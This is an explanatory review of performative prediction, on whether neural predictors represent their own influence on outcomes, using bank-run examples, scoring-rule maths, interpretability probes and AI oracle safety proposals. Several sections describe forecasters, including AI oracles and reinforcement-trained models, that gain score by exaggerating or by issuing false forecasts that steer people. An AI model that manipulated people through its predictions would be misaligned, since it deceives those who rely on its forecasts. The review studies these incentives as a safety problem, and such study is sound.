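# Do Predictive Models Represent Their Own Influence on Outcomes?

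## Predictions that change outcomes, and how to look inside a predictor

A performative prediction is one whose release changes the probability of the outcome it predicts. The usual example is a forecast that a bank will fail. Depositors who read that their bank will probably collapse have a reason to withdraw their money, and if they all withdraw at once, the bank does collapse. The forecaster cannot rely on the bank's condition alone, because the chance of a run depends partly on the published forecast.

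Social scientists have argued for about a century about forecasts that change the outcomes they predict. A narrower question is whether a neural network that makes such a forecast internally encodes the effect the forecast will have, and whether that encoding affects the forecast.

The response function gives, for each forecast the newspaper might print, the true probability of a run once readers have seen it. A fixed point is a forecast that is still correct after it is published. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) works through a version of the bank story with three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. The chance of a run is 10% if the newspaper prints 10% and 90% if it prints 90%, so both forecasts are accurate, but depositors fare very differently under them.

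A continuous response function always has at least one fixed point. You can see this for a yes-or-no outcome by plotting the true probability against the forecast. The curve starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. A response function with a jump in it may have no fixed point. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying exceeds 70%. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. Any forecast above 70% makes the true probability 20%, and any forecast of 70% or lower leaves it at 90%, so no forecast the model releases can be correct.

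Medical predictions can fulfil or defeat themselves, even when nobody intends it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives an example of each. A prediction that a patient will die can fulfil itself by leading doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, while a prediction that a patient will be readmitted to hospital can defeat itself by prompting a follow-up visit that keeps the patient at home. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation system that finds the fastest way out of a concert, sends everyone down it, and so creates a traffic jam.

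### Where the question came from

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, and he too used a bank run to explain it, as the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts. The encyclopaedia article *Self-fulfilling prophecy* reproduces a passage in which he contrasts rumours of insolvency, which ruined his fictitious bank, with predictions about Halley's comet, which do not affect its path. Merton meant false beliefs that come true because people act on them. Performative prediction is broader because it also includes self-defeating forecasts.

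*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the problem of self-defeating forecasts to Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 thesis, which argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because the public can react against them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, responded by using fixed-point theorems to prove that a prediction can influence the outcome and still be correct, but they did not show how to find such predictions.

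The worry about AI arose separately. An AI oracle is a system that its makers try to keep safe by only letting it answer questions. According to Hudson, concern about oracles whose predictions affect outcomes began with *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017). The forum post *Oracle paper* explains that most designs give the oracle an incentive to manipulate people through its answers. Proposed remedies include having the oracle answer as if nobody would ever read the answer, and limiting how much information an answer can carry. According to *underspecification of oracle ai*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, the incentive comes from the scoring, because an oracle judged by its accuracy can do better by making the world easier to predict.

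In October 2019, users of the same site discussed the Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary prediction machine from a story by the researcher Abram Demski. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, suggested that such a machine might well have an entry for itself in its model of the world and treat that entry like any other object. He thought it would need special code to treat the entry as "me". Evan Hubinger disagreed in the comments. He argued that training favours simple networks, and that a network would be simpler if it used the same machinery to make predictions and to model itself, rather than storing a separate description of that machinery. Maxwell replied that a network doesn't automatically know about itself, just as people don't know neuroscience because they have brains. Researchers can now test at least part of this dispute by examining the insides of trained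 networks.

A few months later, *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the formal definition. It introduced a "distribution map", which assigns to each setting of a model's parameters the data that people will generate once they act on that model. In the paper's example, a bank rates a borrower as risky and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The response function is a special case of the distribution map, for a single forecast instead of a whole model. Neither definition refers to the inside of the predictor, so a neural network and a printed table of numbers are equivalent under this theory if they issue the same forecasts.

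### Four claims that are easy to run together

When people say that a model "knows" its forecasts matter, they may mean any of four things:

- Influence: the output affects the outcome. This is a fact about the world, and about who reads the forecast.
- Representation: the model encodes that effect. Some internal state carries information about how the model's own output affects the quantity it predicts. Such a state is a self-influence representation.
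- Use: the representation changes the output. Without that internal state, the model would have issued a different forecast.
- Pursuit: the model selects the output because of the outcome, or the score, that the output brings about.

A predictor can influence outcomes without representing its influence. The table on the office wall, for example, could start a bank run if a newspaper printed it. A predictor might also represent this kind of influence without using it to make forecasts. A network trained on thousands of articles about financial panics might encode that front-page forecasts frighten depositors, yet give the same forecast it would give if nobody were going to read it.

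Use and pursuit are harder to tell apart. A model that raises its forecast of a bank run because readers will react to the forecast is using a representation of its influence, but it may be doing so only to stay accurate. Pursuit would mean that, when forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate, the model chooses one to bring about a particular result. That result might be the bank's failure, or a better accuracy score, since the usual scoring rules give better scores when outcomes are nearly certain.

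*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases its design for safe AI on this distinction. The proposed predictor would forecast the effects of its own released answers as it would forecast anything else, but would have no preference among those effects. The paper treats a forecast of one's own influence as a prediction about the world, which becomes agency only when the forecaster picks its answer in order to influence outcomes. Whether real networks avoid picking answers this way is a separate and contested question.

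We cannot tell whether a model represents its own influence by watching whether its forecasts fulfil themselves. Suppose the newspaper in the bank example uses a crude statistical model and refits it every month, so that each new forecast equals the frequency of runs that followed the last one. In the example with three fixed points, a model that starts slightly above 60% will drift up to 90%, and one that starts slightly below will drift down to 10%. After a year or two the forecasts are accurate and self-fulfilling, even though the model has computed nothing about depositors. It has only copied last month's frequency, and depositors' reactions to each forecast have moved the next one closer to a fixed point.

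Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this. They studied retraining, in which developers repeatedly fit a model to the data that the previous model brought about. If the loss is smooth and strongly convex, and the data do not change too sharply when the model does, retraining converges on a fixed point, a model that is optimal for the data it induces. Oesterheld and colleagues add that when there are several fixed points, the one such a procedure reaches depends on accidents like the starting value, not on any preference over outcomes.

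Predictors can also reach a fixed point without retraining. In a follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell imagines operators who repeatedly ask the same question of a predictor that can see its own last answer and forecast how people will respond to it. The answer changes each time until it reaches one that stays the same, which is a fixed point. Two predictors with no information about themselves could also reach a fixed point if each could see the other's forecast.

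In comments on the earlier post, Demski distinguished a tendency towards self-fulfilling forecasts from making them strategically to reduce prediction error, but conceded that the distinction is blurry. If a person often does what the predictor says he will do, the predictor learns his habits, he becomes more regular, and the predictions that work best as suggestions come to dominate. The person and the predictor together amount to an optimiser, though nobody is optimising for this result. If the predictor learns to anticipate the process, it will predict the end result directly, so some of the convergence will happen inside its own computation, even if the two stages could look identical from outside.

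Behaviour also misleads in the opposite direction. A predictor at a fixed point produces data that agree with its forecasts, and Perdomo remarks that an observer of those data might conclude that the predictor had no influence and was merely very good. Finding out whether a predictor represents or uses information about its own influence therefore requires another kind of evidence, and the obvious place to look is inside the network.

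### Reading and changing a network's internal states

A neural network turns an input into an output through a stack of layers. For each token of text (a word or part of a word), each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. In Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images, each list has 4,096 entries. A single entry may not mean anything to a human reader, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list.

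A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a variable from a model's activations. Suppose an experimenter asks a language model for forecasts about a thousand banks. In half of the prompts, she states that the forecast will appear on a front page, and in the other half, that it will stay in a sealed envelope. She records the activations at one layer and fits a linear classifier (a weighted sum of the activations with a cut-off) to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. If the classifier also works on new prompts, that layer carries information about whether the forecast will be published.

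Finding a trace of the words "front page" in the activations is not enough to show that the model represents its own influence, because those words were in the prompt. The activations would need to encode how the chance of a run changes with the forecast the model gives, and the experimenter would need controls to rule out a probe that had only memorised words.

Even a good probe with good controls shows only that the information is available, not that the rest of the network uses it. The experimenter builds the probe separately from the network, so it can detect a pattern that no later layer uses.

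Experiments have found this gap. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could accurately read the count from the parts of the image that contained the objects, but changing the activations there had no effect on the network's answer. In the middle layers, a probe could barely read the count from the same parts, yet changing the activations there could flip the answer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a probe with access to all 4,096 numbers succeeded at every layer, so its success did not show where the information mattered. Intervention had its largest effect at layer 5.

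The same problem arises with truth, a concept closer to forecasting. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a probe that separates true statements from false ones into smaller features of the network's activity. The features that best matched the probe's weights were often not the ones that drove the model's behaviour. Choosing features by how active they were, as well as by how well they matched the weights, flipped the behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as choosing by match alone.

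These results also cast some doubt on a common rule of thumb, which *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) states as decodability being necessary but not sufficient for a causal role. Decodability is clearly not sufficient, but whether it is necessary depends on the probe. The middle layers of the counting networks mattered a good deal even though a linear probe found little in them, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a representation is absent.

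To test whether a model uses a feature, an experimenter has to change something, for example by deleting information about that feature. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues used a probe to find the directions in the activations that carried a feature, removed those directions, and measured how much the model's performance changed.

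Activation patching replaces a model's activations in one run with those from another. The experimenter runs the sealed-envelope prompt but overwrites the activations at one layer with those she recorded from the front-page prompt, changing nothing else. If the forecast moves towards the front-page forecast, the copied activations carry information that the model uses. She can repeat this at each layer to find where the effect arises.

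Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the network runs. Here the experimenter might average the activations over all the front-page prompts, subtract the average over the sealed-envelope prompts, and add the difference during a run whose prompt doesn't mention publication. She then checks whether the forecasts shift. A probe can also supply the direction, and *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that researchers have used such directions for both measuring and steering.

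If patching changes the model's forecast of a bank run, that is evidence that the model uses the patched representation, but not yet evidence that it pursues an outcome. A model whose output was determined only by accuracy should also give a different forecast when depositors are going to read it.

### Base models and post-trained models

How any such result should look depends on the kind of language model. Developers train a base model on one task, predicting the next token of existing text. They make a post-trained model by training a base model further to act as an assistant, often by reinforcement learning, in which people or other models rate its replies and training makes highly rated replies more likely.

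*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares a base model to a device that predicts what a camera will show, where the "camera" is the process that collects text from the internet. Hubinger and colleagues assume that such a predictor is myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction available and never gives a worse answer now to make later text easier to predict. They are much less sure that this description fits models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Bengio and colleagues object more strongly to that training because it rewards outputs for their effects on the people who judge them. They also worry about base models, because a network that learns to imitate human writing may also pick up human drives.

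During its original training, a base model cannot influence the text it has to predict, because that text already exists. Lukas Finnveden generally expected training to favour predictors that find fixed points, but in the Predict-O-Matic discussion he agreed that a model trained only on data it could not affect, and then frozen, probably would not behave that way. A forum comment, *Can’t we avoid this just by being careful about credit assignment?*, similarly argues that training rewards self-fulfilling forecasts if people read and act on them before the outcome is known, but not if nobody sees them. The commenter doubts that keeping forecasts unseen during training is enough for a very capable model, which could work out from first principles that self-fulfilling forecasts exist.

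A much weaker model could learn the same thing from text, since the internet has many stories about forecasts that moved markets. In a base model, a representation of its own influence would therefore have to come from text about other forecasters. A post-trained model could also learn one from records of how people responded to its replies.

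## What accuracy rewards and what training can teach

Developers usually train a forecasting model by scoring its accuracy. Whether representing its own influence would improve the model's score therefore depends on which forecast scores best when forecasts affect outcomes.

A proper scoring rule scores the accuracy of forecasts so that a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome does best, on average, by honestly reporting a probability. One example is the Brier score, the squared error of the forecast. A forecaster who gives an event probability p loses (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it does not. Another example is the logarithmic score. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the usual training loss for language models is this score with the sign reversed.

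A strictly proper scoring rule guarantees that the honest report gets the best expected score only if the forecaster has no effect on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the guarantee fails without that condition. For any such rule and any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function that has this forecast as its only fixed point, but under which another, inaccurate forecast gets a better expected score.

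### Three reports about one bank

Suppose a newspaper forecasts the chance that a small bank will fail this year. If nobody sees a forecast, the chance of failure is 0.3. If the newspaper prints a forecast p, the chance becomes 0.3 + 0.5p, so printing 0.4 would raise it to 0.5.

A blind predictor reports what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, which is 0.3. A self-consistent predictor reports a fixed point, so it solves p = 0.3 + 0.5p and reports 0.6. A score-maximising predictor reports whatever earns the best expected score, taking into account the report's own effect on the outcome.

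If the forecast is p and the true probability is q, the expected Brier loss is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term measures how far the forecast is from the true probability. The second measures how uncertain the event is, and it remains even when the forecast is perfect. It is largest when q is 0.5 and falls to zero as the event becomes certain or impossible. A forecaster with no influence on the event can reduce only the first term, but the newspaper can reduce both.

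| Report | True probability after release | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from uncertainty | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (blind) | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.2475 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 (self-consistent) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 (score-maximising) | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

In this example the total simplifies to 0.30 − 0.1p, so a higher forecast always scores better and the best forecast is 1.0. A newspaper that cared only about its Brier score would announce that the bank was certain to fail, although the true chance would be 0.8.

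A small step away from the fixed point shows why. If the newspaper prints 0.62 instead of 0.60, the true probability rises to 0.61. The forecast is off by 0.01, which adds 0.0001 to the expected squared error. But the event has become slightly more predictable, which reduces the expected squared error by 0.0021. Near a fixed point, the penalty for a small exaggeration grows with its square, while the gain grows in proportion to its size, so a small enough exaggeration nearly always lowers the expected error.

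The same argument works for other proper scoring rules. Oesterheld and colleagues use a standard result that every proper scoring rule has the form

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where S is the expected score (higher is better), G is a convex function and g is its slope. G(q) is the score that an honest forecaster expects when the true probability is q. Because G is convex, it rises towards at least one of the extremes, and for symmetric rules like the Brier score it rises towards both. If f is the response function, the true probability is f(p), and the expected score changes with the forecast at the rate

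g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p).

At a fixed point, f(p) equals p, so the first term is zero. The second term is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or if G is flat there, which for the Brier score happens only at 0.5. Otherwise the forecaster can improve the score by moving away from the fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the response function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, a best-scoring report strictly between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a fixed point.

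The gap between the best report and the true probability depends on the forecaster's influence. Under the Brier score, it is at most half the steepest slope of the response function. In the bank example, that limit is 0.25 and the actual gap is 0.2. If the response function were 0.48 + 0.2p, the fixed point would still be 0.6, but the best report would be about 0.63, with a true probability of about 0.61.

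The best report also depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who declares something certain and is wrong, so a report of 1.0 about this bank is never the best one. The best report is then about 0.82 and the true probability about 0.71, so the forecaster still exaggerates, but less than with a report of 1.0.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated linear response functions and the quadratic score, equivalent to the Brier score. The best-scoring report was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. These were toy settings, and nobody knows how steep real response functions tend to be.

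For yes-or-no events, if there is a limit on how steep the response function is, a proper scoring rule can in principle keep the best report as close to the truth as you like. But such rules make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. They warn that a model trained this way might forecast badly where accuracy earns little reward. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

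### How retraining gets to 0.6

The result about scoring rules describes a forecaster who picks the best-scoring report. Ordinary training may never produce one.

Suppose the newspaper's statistician starts with records from before anyone printed forecasts, and so reports 0.3 for every bank of this type. Once the newspaper prints that figure, 45% of these banks fail. The statistician refits the model to the new data and reports 0.45, after which 52.5% fail. The next two forecasts are 0.525 and 0.5625. Each round halves the remaining distance to 0.6.

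Oesterheld and colleagues note that this procedure converges from any starting point when the slope of f stays below 1. The procedure does not require the model to represent its own influence.

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that reduces the loss. If developers release a forecast, wait for the outcome and then make the adjustment, they calculate how a different forecast would have scored on the outcome that occurred. This calculation leaves out the fact that a different forecast might have led to a different outcome. In the bank example, the average adjustment is proportional to 0.6 − p, so the forecast moves towards 0.6 and stays there. If the calculation also included the forecast's effect on the bank, the adjustment would be upwards at every value of p, and the forecast would rise to 1.0.

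Some training methods include that effect without anyone intending it. For example, a learner might try reports of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 at random and track the average loss for each. The averages would settle near 0.27, 0.24 and 0.20, so it would choose 1.0, the report with the lowest loss. Oesterheld and colleagues note that Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the score of each possible output, would behave this way. So would policy gradients, which make outputs more likely when they have received good scores. This can also happen if developers train by ordinary gradient descent but then choose among learning algorithms by their accumulated scores.

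The learner in this example stores only three averages and no information about depositors. A forecast of 1.0 is therefore no better evidence than a forecast of 0.6 that a learner represents its own influence. The two learners differ in how training assigned credit, which an observer cannot infer from the forecasts alone.

The distinction matters for post-trained models because developers often train them with policy gradients. If people act on a model's forecasts before the outcomes are known, the model can earn a higher reward by exaggerating.

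### Models that learned only from the past

Many forecasting models, such as base models, learn only from data that their own forecasts could not affect. Hubinger and colleagues argue that such training gives a model no incentive to account for its influence, and also none to ignore it, because the data contain no cases where the model's forecast would be expected to change the outcome but didn't. How the model behaves once people read its forecasts depends on how it generalises to situations unlike its training data.

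Three networks could be trained on old records of banks like this one, from before anyone printed forecasts. After release, one would behave as a blind predictor, another as a self-consistent predictor and the third as a score-maximising predictor. On the old records, all three output 0.3 and have identical training losses, because their forecasts have no effect on banks whose outcomes are already settled. Their forecasts differ only after the newspaper starts printing them, so developers cannot tell from the historical data which of the three they have.

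The data may still contain hints. Hubinger and colleagues point out that historical text probably includes people and earlier models taking their own predictions into account when they reason about the future. A close predecessor of the model may even have influenced some of that text. A network that learned to imitate this reasoning might apply it to itself. In their example, developers train a model on past stock prices and news, then ask it for a price a year from now and trade on the answer. If the model represents this, its own forecast becomes one of the things it has to predict. It might then forecast a fall that happens because investors believe the forecast and sell.

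They consider that a model might follow this reasoning for a few steps and then stop. In the bank example, a model that accounted for readers seeing the blind forecast of 0.3 would report 0.45. If it accounted for them seeing 0.45 instead, it would report 0.525. The statistician got the same numbers by refitting, so a forecast of 0.525 could come from a model that reasoned two steps ahead about readers or from a very simple model that somebody had retrained twice.

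Oesterheld and colleagues describe another way that a model trained on historical data could reach 0.6. Suppose the model always tries to match its forecast to its beliefs about what will happen, rather than choosing the forecast that would score best. If those beliefs correctly account for the forecast's influence, the model will keep adjusting until the two agree, which happens only at a fixed point. Such a model could report 0.6 the first time anyone consulted it, with no retraining, and it would be using a representation of its influence only to remain accurate.

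### Learning the effect from recorded forecasts

Historical data can include past forecasts. For example, a lender may have years of files showing each borrower's finances, the risk score the lender gave and whether the borrower repaid. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) asked when a learner can use such data to work out how the predictions themselves affect outcomes. The learner tries to estimate the average outcome for people with given features if someone set the prediction to a chosen value, regardless of what the model would normally predict for them. In effect, the learner estimates a separate response function for each set of features.

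If the old predictor always gave the same prediction for the same features, the effect of predictions on outcomes is generally impossible to recover. Suppose a newspaper has printed 0.6 for every bank with a certain balance sheet, and 60% of those banks have failed. These records fit a response function of 0.3 + 0.5p, where p is the forecast, but they fit equally well if readers ignore forecasts and 60% of such banks fail anyway. More records of the same kind would not help, because all of these banks received the same forecast.

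Randomly varying the forecast solves the problem. If the newspaper prints 0.5 for half of these banks and 0.7 for the other half, 55% of the first half and 65% of the second half will fail. A 20-point difference in the forecast produces a 10-point difference in the failure rate, so the slope is 0.5. The method works only for forecasts that the newspaper had some chance of printing. To estimate the failure rate after a forecast of 0.1, the learner would have to assume that the slope stays the same. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that some systems already add random noise to their predictions to protect privacy, which would be enough. They also accept that many institutions will not randomise on purpose, because a lender, for example, would have to set some people's interest rates partly by chance.

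They found two other conditions that allow a learner to recover the effect from a deterministic predictor. Both assume that a person's features and the prediction make separate contributions to the outcome that add together.

One condition is that the predictor is more complicated than the relationship it models. Suppose that without risk scores, default rates would fall in a straight line as income rises, but the lender's score changes with income along a curve. If the score's effect on default is also a straight line, any curve in the observed default rates must come from the score. The other condition is that predictions fall into categories. Borrowers just above and just below the cut-off for "high risk" have nearly identical finances but receive different labels, so a jump in defaults at the cut-off measures the effect of the label. If the effects of finances and labels do not add together,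 this comparison is reliable only near the cut-off.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions in simulations based on census income data. They trained models to predict outcomes from people's features and the old predictor's output, then replaced the old predictor with a very different one. When one of the three conditions held, the models stayed accurate. Models trained without the old predictions became less accurate as the simulated influence grew stronger. When none of the conditions held, including the old predictions made the models worse.

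All of this assumes that a prediction affects only the outcome of the person it concerns. A forecast about one bank could easily violate this assumption, since it may cause depositors at another bank to panic.

These conditions also limit what a neural network can learn about its influence from such data. A network might guess the effect of forecasts from general knowledge about depositors, but it could not use records from a deterministic forecaster to correct a wrong guess. Ordinary text has the same weakness, because it contains many forecasts and their outcomes but forecasters rarely randomise. If a bank failed after a gloomy forecast, the forecast may have frightened depositors, or the forecaster may have read the bank's accounts carefully. A language model may learn more from text that explains how forecasts frighten depositors than from the recorded outcomes.

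Even a network that learned the response function perfectly might not represent its own influence. To do so, it would also have to treat the forecast it is about to give as the one readers will see. A network trained on the newspaper's archive could model the effect of the newspaper's forecasts very well without ever applying what it learned to its own forecasts.

### Four routes, and which of them need a representation

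Hudson lists four ways in which predictors might come to exploit their influence on outcomes, even if nobody deliberately trains them to do so.

One route is search. A model might compare several possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score, either because its designers built it to or because it learned to during training. To choose 1.0 over 0.6 in the bank example, the model has to estimate a different probability of failure for each forecast. If it used the same probability for all of them, it would report that probability. This route therefore requires a self-influence representation that affects the output.

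Another is selection by something other than gradient descent. Developers might train many models and keep the ones with the best scores, or customers might abandon companies whose forecasts do badly. Neither process requires a model to represent its own influence. For example, three companies might sell bank forecasts in three similar towns, one always printing 0.3, another 0.6 and the third 1.0. The third would have the best Brier score and drive the others out of business.

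Hudson's next route is generalisation from historical data, in which a model trained only on past data is deployed where it can influence the outcome. This route requires the model to represent that influence somehow.

Finally, Hudson allows that developers might create powerful models without gradient-based updates. Such models would differ in whether they need to represent their own influence. A hand-built planner that simulates readers' reactions would need to, but simple rules produced by an evolutionary process would not.

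So a predictor that appears to manipulate outcomes may have no representation of its influence for a probe to find, only a habit that happened to score well. That habit can score badly where forecasts don't affect outcomes. If depositors in a fourth town ignore forecasts, the chance of failure there stays at 0.3, and the company that always prints 1.0 has an expected Brier loss of 0.70. A model that searched for the best forecast using an accurate representation of its influence would switch to 0.3 and have an expected loss of only 0.21.

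### Forecasts that depend on how people respond

Asking for conditional forecasts can avoid these difficulties. In the bank example, suppose the large depositors leave with probability p when the newspaper prints p. The bank fails with probability 0.8 if they leave and 0.3 if they stay. The overall chance of failure is 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p), which is 0.3 + 0.5p again. The newspaper could instead print the 0.8 and the 0.3 as two conditional forecasts, and both would be correct whatever depositors did after reading them.

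*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) works out when this succeeds. In the usual case, the forecast affects the outcome only through the response named in the condition, and no hidden factor affects both the response and the outcome. The true conditional probabilities are then the same whatever the forecaster says. If the forecaster knows only which things can affect which, and not how strongly, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the condition completely separates the forecast from the outcome.

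Conditional forecasts can be correct even when any single forecast would make itself wrong. In one of their examples, policymakers introduce social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 cases above one half. Distancing prevents the cases, and without it there are many, so no single forecast can be correct. The pair "many cases without distancing, few cases with it" is correct. Climate scientists make conditional forecasts when they project temperatures for different levels of pollution.

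The blind forecast of 0.3 is also a forecast conditional on nobody seeing it. To obtain such forecasts, Hubinger and colleagues consider having people commit to ignoring the model's answer if a random number generator produces a certain result, then asking the model what will happen in that case. They doubt this would remove every effect of the answer, because another AI system might predict what the model would have said, and people might read that prediction instead. In Boeken and colleagues' terms, the condition would not completely separate the forecast from the outcome.

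A forecaster can give correct conditional forecasts without representing its own influence, because the right answers don't depend on what it says. But only one of the conditions comes true, so the forecaster is scored only on its forecast for that condition.

Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. A decision maker can choose between two actions, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with a 25% chance, and takes whichever the forecaster rates more likely to succeed. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes the first action and the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives the first action a 20% chance, the decision maker takes the second, so the false forecast is never tested. The second action's outcome is also easier to predict, so the forecaster's expected loss falls to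 about 0.19.

The same incentive exists in the bank example. An honest forecaster's expected loss is 0.16 if the large depositors leave and 0.21 if they stay, so it would do better by scaring them away with a false forecast of what will happen if they stay. To do this deliberately, it would have to represent how depositors choose as well as how banks fail.

Othman and Sandholm proved that the problem is general. As Hudson recounts their result, when a decision maker consults a single forecaster and takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that this is the action they really prefer. Boeken and colleagues show that when people can respond to forecasts in other ways, ordinary scoring rules may not even ensure an honest forecast for the action people take. If nearly correct forecasts happen to lead people to the harder-to-predict action,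 the forecaster can get a better score by giving wrong forecasts for both actions.

As one remedy, they propose penalizing the forecaster for inaccuracy but not for uncertainty. In the original bank example, the inaccuracy losses for reports of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 were 0.0225, 0 and 0.04, so a forecaster scored on these alone would choose 0.6. However, estimating inaccuracy requires knowing how often the event happens after a given forecast. For yes-or-no events, their method needs at least two observed outcomes for each condition that might occur, which is impossible for a one-off event such as the failure of a particular bank.

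They also show that a forecaster's reward can depend mainly on how well things turn out for the decision maker, with a small bonus for accuracy. The forecaster then does best by recommending the best action and forecasting its result honestly. However, the decision maker has to state exactly how good each outcome would be, and has to know how much the actions differ in value to keep the bonus too small to change which one the forecaster recommends.

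Hudson's remedy is to use two or more forecasters and score each one relative to the others. A forecaster that steers the decision maker towards a more predictable action gives the others the same easier question, so its relative score does not improve. It can gain only by being more accurate than the rest. Assuming that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, Hudson proves that when the decision maker judges each action by the most favourable forecast any forecaster gives for it, every equilibrium leads to the action the decision maker prefers, with honest forecasts for that action. The same paper also tests the remedy by training models in a toy environment.

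## Training experiments in which predictions affect outcomes

Nobody knows exactly how a real bank or economy responds to a forecast, so it is hard to tell whether a forecaster has correctly allowed for its own influence. A few researchers have avoided this problem by training predictors in small artificial environments whose rules specify the effect of each output. They can then calculate which behaviour would exploit that effect and check whether training produces it.

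### An oracle that learns only from unread forecasts

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, designed to have no incentive to manipulate its readers. Each time the oracle answers, there is a small chance that nobody will read the answer. If nobody does, an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. If people do read the answer, the reward is zero whatever happens. Since only unread answers can earn a reward, the oracle's best answer is a prediction of what would happen if nobody read it.

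In an experiment that illustrates the design, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons learns to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Its only input is the company's identity. If nobody sees the forecast, the first company makes a profit of 25, the second makes 24, and so on down to 0. If the public sees it, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have made 6 makes 7.8 after a published forecast of 6.

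The network learned only from the unread forecasts, and its mean squared error on those fell to zero. Its error on published forecasts stayed above zero because it was still predicting what would happen if nobody read them. Under these rules, if a network perfectly predicts the profits companies earn when their forecasts go unread, every company whose forecast is published will earn 30% more than forecast, giving a mean squared error of about 19.

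For the company that would have made 6, the fixed point is 10.5. A score-maximising predictor would also report 10.5, because the forecast determines the profit exactly, leaving no uncertainty to reduce. The experiment can therefore identify a blind predictor, but it cannot tell a self-consistent predictor from a score-maximising one.

The training was almost certain to produce a blind predictor, because the network never received feedback on a published forecast and its input didn't indicate whether anyone would read the answer. A list of 26 numbers could have replaced the network. The experiment therefore shows that developers can get blind forecasts from a very simple predictor by choosing which episodes it learns from, but it doesn't show what a network with general knowledge of investors would do after the same training.

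Armstrong and O'Rorke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer has gone unread. The first oracle might predict this and forecast what will happen after people read the second oracle's answer. Its forecast would then take the influence of forecasts into account, even though nobody had read its own answer.

### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

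An algorithm can also improve its score by changing the data it will face later. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news site that judges its recommendation system by how well it predicts clicks. The system can improve its score by learning what its users like, but its score also rises if users who are hard to predict leave.

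They distinguish three conditions an incentive can meet. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the learner does behave that way. Any supervised learner could improve its test score by fitting the test data, so that incentive is present. Developers normally hide it by keeping the test data out of training. A recommendation system might not pursue even a revealed incentive if it is too hard to work out which articles drive people away.

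"Pursued" describes only behaviour here. A learner that acquires a rewarded habit by chance counts as pursuing the incentive, even if it doesn't choose its outputs because of their expected effects.

When a learner doesn't pursue an incentive, it is hard to know whether the incentive was hidden or the learner was too weak to pursue it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two extremely simple environments, which they call unit tests, where any learner should pursue the incentive if it is revealed.

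In one test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will have no variance in the next round, making it perfectly predictable. A learner fails if it makes this worse prediction now and benefits from it later. The test closely resembles performative prediction but isn't an exact case, because the prediction affects a different number from the one it is about.

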